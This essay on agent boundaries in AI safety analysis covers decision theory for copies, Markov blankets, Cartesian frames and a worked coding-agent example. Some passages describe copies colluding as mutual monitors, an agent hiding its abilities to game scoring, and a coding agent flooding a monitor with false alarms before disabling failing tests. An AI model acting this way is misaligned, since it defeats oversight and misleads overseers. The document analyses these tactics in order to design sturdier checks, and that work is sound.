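Decision theories differ over which node an agent should imagine changing. In causal decision theory, the agent imagines changing only its own action while the other policy stays fixed, so the theory recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's action as evidence about the shared program, and so about the other player, which makes cooperation look better. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, the agent in effect imagines changing the shared program, and both players' choices change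 with it.

Evidential and functional decision theory agree about copies but can disagree in other cases. If two unrelated programs share a power supply, a dip in voltage might sometimes make both defect. One program's defection would then be evidence of the other's, but rewriting one program would not change the other's behaviour. Evidential decision theory treats this correlation as relevant to the choice, while functional decision theory does not.

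The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe can learn about such links, because it updates its beliefs about universes on its own actions in the evidential way. Suppose it considers two universes equally likely, one in which both players nearly always cooperate and one in which both nearly always defect. Before it acts, it expects the other player to cooperate about half the time. Given that it cooperates itself, it is almost certain that the other will too. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link by comparing the probability of a universe with the product of the separate probabilities of its policy π and its environment ν:

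S = log₂ [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))].

Here S = log₂ [0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = 1 bit. If all four combinations of policies were equally likely, S would be 0.

They prove that an agent whose prior has no such links behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that stands outside its environment. Adding a self-model therefore doesn't change behaviour unless the prior also contains these links. They also prove that a prior favouring simple universes always contains some such links. A universe with two similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior gives it more weight.

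Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games, these agents come arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about links. Ordinary Bayesian agents approach a Nash equilibrium instead. The result requires each agent's prior to give some weight to the true universe, including the agent itself. They show that this is possible in two ways, by extending reflective oracles to embedded agents and by constructing a universal predictor that can reason about programs that use it.

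These theorems permit cooperation between copies but don't guarantee it. An agent's beliefs may be wrong about actions it never tries, and the equilibrium reflects the true links only under extra conditions. The agents are also idealised, with hypotheses about every computable universe. Still, Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is a practical choice because current foundation models learn conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions.

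### Copies that check each other

Meulemans and colleagues name AI systems built on the same base model as a natural source of linked behaviour. Such links undermine the common assumption in oversight that a second AI system provides an independent check on the first, though their paper doesn't study oversight.

Shared mistakes are part of the problem. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 1% of the time. If the monitors are identical and see the same input, both miss it 10% of the time, and the second adds nothing. If they share a blind spot that covers 5% of harmful actions and their other misses are independent, both miss the same action about 5.3% of the time, more than five times the 1% an analyst would get by multiplying their separate rates.

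Shared incentives can also defeat the check. Suppose two instances monitor each other under the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, where covering for the other counts as cooperating and reporting it counts as defecting. Independent players report each other, so the scheme appears to work. Exact copies that reason evidentially cover for each other, because each expects 2 from covering and 1 from reporting. They don't need a secret channel to do this, so a search of their messages would find no sign of a conspiracy.

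A larger bounty for whistleblowing may not help. The reward for being the only one to report makes no difference to exact copies, because neither is ever the only one. If m is 0.9, that reward would have to rise from 3 to more than 9 before reporting became the better choice. Raising the payoff when both report is more effective, because anything above 2 is enough for exact copies.

This failure depends on how the systems reason. Copies that follow causal decision theory would report each other under the original payoffs, although they could still share a blind spot. An agent's design therefore sets a boundary by determining whether the agent takes the link between the copies into account. An analyst who models the two systems as separate players doesn't remove that link, because it is a fact about the systems themselves.

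Two instances with identical weights can still make different choices, because they may have different instructions, see different evidence or sample their outputs at random. The members of the agent teams described earlier all ran on one model but behaved differently in different roles. Meulemans and colleagues point out that separately developed agents can also arrive at similar strategies because they face similar tasks, so buying the monitor from another company may make its choices less correlated with the agent's without making them independent. Engineers would have to measure how often both systems fail on the same case to find out how much protection the second one adds.

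## How to choose a boundary and test whether a conclusion depends on it

When a conclusion about an AI system changes with the boundary, the analyst has to find out whether the system has changed or only its description. Jiang's example illustrates this clearly because only the guarantee differs between the two descriptions. The example is a contextual bandit, a one-step task in which a learner sees a context, takes an action and receives a reward. A single action earns a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in another, both situations are equally likely, and the learner always predicts 0.5.

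The standard guarantee for the learned policy's expected reward v is

v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

In this formula, v* is the best achievable expected reward, C reflects how well the data cover the available actions, and ε is the error from limited data or imperfect fitting. ε_approx is the average squared gap between the learner's best available prediction and the true mean reward in each context. With one action and unlimited data, C is 1 and ε is 0. If the analyst describes two contexts, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 in each, so ε_approx is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is worthless because no reward is below 0. If the analyst instead describes a single context with a random reward, the prediction exactly matches the mean reward of 0.5, so the guarantee is 0.5.

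### Quantities that stay the same

Jiang proposes stating both assumptions and guarantees in terms that don't depend on the boundary. The analysis may refer to contexts and actions only through the predictions the learner could make, averaged over data the system would naturally produce. Analyses usually assume that one available prediction function gives the right mean reward in every context. Jiang requires only that the function's average prediction match the average reward under every policy the learner might adopt. A constant prediction of 0.5 meets this requirement under both descriptions, so the guarantee is 0.5 in both.

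A learner that minimises squared error can reject a function whose predictions have the right average. Suppose both contexts always give a reward of 0.5. One function predicts 1 for the first context and 0 for the second, while another predicts 0.6 for both. The first function has the right average but a mean squared error of 0.25. The second has an error of only 0.01, so the learner picks it even though its average is wrong. Jiang therefore adds a condition that lets the learner identify a valid function by its squared error.

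The expected reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times. But the best policy, and the reward it would earn, do depend on the boundary. For example, a program that bets on simulated coin tosses and earns 1 for each correct call will average 0.5 per toss if it always calls heads, wherever the boundary is drawn. No policy can do better if the state leaves out the simulator's random-number generator, but if the state includes the generator, every toss is predictable and the best policy earns 1 per toss. The claim that always calling heads is optimal is therefore true only if the boundary leaves out the generator.

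Jiang doesn't suggest abandoning analyses that depend on the boundary, since their stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier. But a safety claim is better supported if people can check it by running the system.

### Whether agency depends on the description

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent depends on how an observer describes it. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and say an observer must make four commitments before measuring it.

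An observer has to choose where to draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The observer also has to decide what counts as the source of an action. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall that collapses under a wrecking ball does not originate its own movement, but a causal model shows this difference only if it contains suitable variables. The observer also needs a rule for which goals count, since even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of doing so. Finally, the observer has to decide what counts as adapting. A policy with a fixed response to each input adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the policy has to change how it responds to the same input.

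Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument. They leave it to future work to define these frames formally and prove that agency depends on them. They also leave open how to choose a frame.

Kenton and colleagues show the same dependence in a causal model. In their example, a designer's blueprint determines which thermometer a factory makes, and the thermometer determines whether readings are correct. Their procedure labels these variables differently depending on which of them the modeller includes.

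| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| Thermometer and correct reading | Not included | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | Not included |

The models in the table don't make conflicting predictions, even though deleting a variable can turn a chance node into a decision. This is a reason to doubt that an analyst could reach any verdict about safety by choosing the right variables. Suppose people start measuring temperature on a different scale. In the model with all three variables, the designer draws a new blueprint and the factory makes a different thermometer. The model without the blueprint also predicts a different thermometer. The model without correct readings can't represent the change of scale, so it doesn't contradict the others.

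Two accurate models must agree on every prediction that both can express. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and an experiment can help show which. The actor-critic diagram that treated the actor as a chance node was therefore a mistake, not just another point of view. But a prediction must specify what can adapt. Rewiring a heater doesn't change a thermostat that has already been built, but it does change what the thermostat's designers would build.

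This reply to the charge of arbitrariness works for predictions but not for labels. The prediction "If agitation stopped bringing clicks and the engineers retrained the news assistant, it would show fewer sensational articles" is true or false whatever we count as the agent. The label in "The assistant manipulates its readers" may not be true or false in the same way, because people disagree about what manipulation is. The choice of variables still matters too, because a model with no variable for readers' misery can't be used to predict it.

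### What causal experiments require

Kenton and colleagues' procedure is the most direct way to check a boundary, but it takes a lot of work because it tests every ordered pair of nodes with the rest held fixed. The mouse example has three variables and three mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs. Even if each node had only two settings, the other four nodes could take 16 combinations for each pair, so the full procedure could need 480 comparisons. Many of these would involve retraining the mouse. Faster methods exist, but they usually need more assumptions.

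To guarantee a correct result, the experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way they choose. An engineer can do this with a click counter, but nobody can freely choose how a reader's opinions depend on the articles.

The procedure also assumes the variables have already been chosen. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that matter to the question and that people know how to measure and change. The possible values of each variable should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. "Total clicks" and "clicks on sensational articles" break the last rule, since the total can't be smaller than the part. Kenton and colleagues warn that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds an agent at all.

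### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for a boundary in the statistics of the system. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that the outside can affect the inside only through the blanket. Over time, this means that

P(inside next | inside now, blanket now, outside now) = P(inside next | inside now, blanket now).

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which draws on work by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, gives the example of a person whose skin and senses form the blanket. Light, for instance, reaches the brain through the eyes. An influence that bypasses the blanket is an infiltration, and the paper proposes defining violations of a person's boundary as infiltrations. Real blankets leak, as when viruses get in or brain waves get out, but people and bacteria work to limit the leaks.

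An analyst might choose the channel that delivers clicks as the news assistant's blanket. The condition then fails every week, when the engineers overwrite the policy file by another route. The analyst could restore the condition by adding the engineers' access to the blanket, but the blanket would then include more than the assistant's observations. The test is useful here because it reveals a route that a dualistic model leaves out.

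Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, objected that a Markov blanket can't be used to find an agent in the first place. When a grasshopper jumps, the variables that separated it from its surroundings a moment ago no longer do so. As a commenter on *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* puts it, anyone who knows which variables form the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is. The same commenter still thinks that agent boundaries are basically Markov blankets. One reply to Demski is that a blanket need not be a fixed set of nodes in a causal graph. Demski no longer endorses the original criticism, but how to handle things that move remains unsettled.

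Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind Markov blankets to networks without cycles or time, whereas an agent and its surroundings keep affecting each other. Even a perfect blanket wouldn't identify an agent, because a rock also has reasonably clear boundaries, as *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* points out. An analyst would still need a test of adaptation to tell a rock from an agent such as a grasshopper.

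### Many boundaries over one world

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides a way to compare many boundaries rather than a way to find a single correct one. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an option and an environment. We can write it as a table with the agent's options as rows and the environments as columns. For the news assistant and its supervisor, each entry might be the type of article that reaches the reader.

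| | Supervisor allows the pick | Supervisor substitutes a sober article |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant picks a sensational article | Sensational | Sober |
| Assistant picks a sober article | Sober | Sober |

In Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, each row represents one of the agent's options and lists its possible results. An agent can ensure an outcome if at least one row contains only that outcome, and can prevent it if at least one row doesn't contain it. The agent controls the outcome if it can do both. The assistant can ensure that a sober article goes out but can't prevent it, so it doesn't control which type the reader sees. If the analyst counts the supervisor as part of the agent, the combined agent can bring about either outcome, so it does control which type the reader sees. Garrabrant and colleagues call moving part of the environment into the agent internalising, and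 the reverse externalising.

What an agent can observe also depends on the frame. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. For example, someone who can decide to carry an umbrella only when it rains can observe the rain. If the analyst moves the weather into the agent, the agent controls the rain and can no longer observe it. Garrabrant proves that, except in degenerate cases, no agent can both control and observe the same fact.

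Frames can differ in level of detail as well as in where the boundary lies. Garrabrant and colleagues relate this to a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked what guarantees that the best act in a simplified model is still the best in a more detailed one. Cartesian frames provide a way to state the problem precisely but don't solve it.

The framework can also represent agents with no clear physical edge. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant distinguishes sorting the world's objects into inside and outside from splitting the world's possible states into two independent factors. Every division of objects gives a division of states, but some divisions of states don't correspond to any division of objects. For example, an algorithm that runs on several computers is easier to describe by its states than by a list of atoms.

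Cartesian frames don't yet include probabilities, which is their main limitation for safety work. They describe what an agent could do, so an analyst can't use them alone to work out what the agent has an incentive to do.

### What a model puts inside the agent

Most of these models include little detail about what happens inside the boundary. A Cartesian world model is a POMDP without a reward function and with a set of internal states added for the agent. Four maps connect the parts. "Observe" produces an observation from the environment, "orient" updates the internal state, "decide" chooses an action from that state, and "execute" updates the environment. Designers can then write goals about consequences, such as future states of the environment, or about the agent's own structure, such as which "decide" map it uses.

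An agent that picks the action that will win the most approval might persuade its overseer that it is conscious and deserves reward. An agent that adopts the decision rule its overseer most approves of has less reason to do this, because an openly manipulative rule would score badly. This agent might still adopt a rule that only looks safe.

Structural goals can also create incentives through the questions people choose to ask. Suppose a goal scores a decision rule by the share of questions it answers correctly, and the agent can answer every easy question and half of the hard ones. If people ask equal numbers of each, it scores 0.75. If it seems unable to handle hard questions, people may ask only easy ones and it scores 1, so the agent has a reason to hide its ability to answer hard questions.

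*Pitfalls of the agent model* (Flint, 2021) focuses on the assumption that an agent's decision rule stays the same. It lists 12 errors that can follow when people apply this assumption to themselves, other people or machines. Someone who puts off a tax return may expect to be just as willing to do it next month, and overlook that each delay strengthens a habit of delaying. Engineers may assume that a powerful AI system must run an unchanging algorithm, and conclude that they have to solve every philosophical and technical problem before they build one. This conclusion, which Flint calls the agency hand-off fallacy, ignores designs that people could keep changing.

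Flint accepts that the assumption of a fixed policy works well for a robot vacuum cleaner, and that abandoning it completely would invalidate many basic theorems. Some theory survives, as the results of Everitt, Filan and colleagues on self-modifying agents show. An analyst can assume a fixed policy for a first calculation, then ask who or what could change it.

### Testing a conclusion about a coding agent

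These methods suggest a procedure for testing a safety claim. Suppose a company uses a coding agent, and a separate monitoring program gives each code change a suspicion score. A human reviews any change that scores above a threshold. The company wants to know whether the agent has an incentive to weaken this check.

In the first week, the agent can write plain code for 5 points or cluttered code for 4. The cluttered code is harmless but causes many false alarms. In the second week, it can fix a bug properly for 4 points or take a shortcut, such as disabling the failing test. The shortcut earns 10 points if it goes unnoticed and 0 if a reviewer catches it. Reviewers currently catch 90% of shortcuts, so a shortcut is worth 1 point on average.

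The analyst first lists the variables in the question: code style, the number of false alarms, the threshold, the share of shortcuts caught and the agent's points. People can measure and change all of these. "Whether the agent is being deceptive" should not be on the list, because nobody knows how to set it.

Next, the analyst checks whether any rule assumed to be fixed actually adapts. The threshold is the doubtful one here. The analyst could have someone else submit cluttered but harmless code and see how the engineers respond. Suppose they raise the threshold after a week of false alarms to save the reviewers' time, and reviewers then catch only 30% of shortcuts. A shortcut is now worth 7 points, so cluttered code followed by a shortcut earns 4 + 7 = 11 points, compared with 9 for plain code and a proper fix.

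The analyst then repeats the calculation under each plausible boundary.

| Boundary | Plan favoured | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold is fixed, and the agent maximises points over both weeks | Plain code, proper fix | 9 |
| Threshold rises after false alarms, and the agent maximises points over both weeks | Cluttered code, shortcut | 11 |
| Threshold rises after false alarms, but training scores each week separately | Plain code, proper fix | 9 |
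| Training scores each week separately, but engineers keep the version with the most points over both weeks | Cluttered code, shortcut | 11 |
| Engineers recognise the tactic and leave the threshold alone | Plain code, proper fix | 9 |

An analyst who treats the threshold as fixed when it rises has described the system wrongly. Scoring each week separately changes the design and removes the agent's incentive to write cluttered code. Selecting versions by their two-week totals can bring the behaviour back if some version happens to write cluttered code in the first week. The outcome also depends on whether the engineers follow a routine or respond as players who understand what the agent is doing.

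The claim that the agent has no incentive to write cluttered code therefore depends on the boundary. The claim that a proper fix beats a shortcut at the current threshold holds in every row, but it offers little protection if the threshold can change. Even an agent trained on each week separately would take the shortcut if another team's messy code had caused the engineers to raise the threshold.

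The analyst can reach a more useful conclusion by calculating how far the catch rate c can fall before the agent gains from cluttered code or shortcuts. The agent gains from cluttered code only if 4 + 10(1 − c) exceeds 9, so c must be below 50%. It gains from a shortcut only if 10(1 − c) exceeds 4, so c must be below 60%. Under all five boundaries in the table, the agent therefore gains nothing from either as long as reviewers catch more than 60% of shortcuts. If the agent could edit the monitor itself, the analyst would need to add another row and repeat the calculation.
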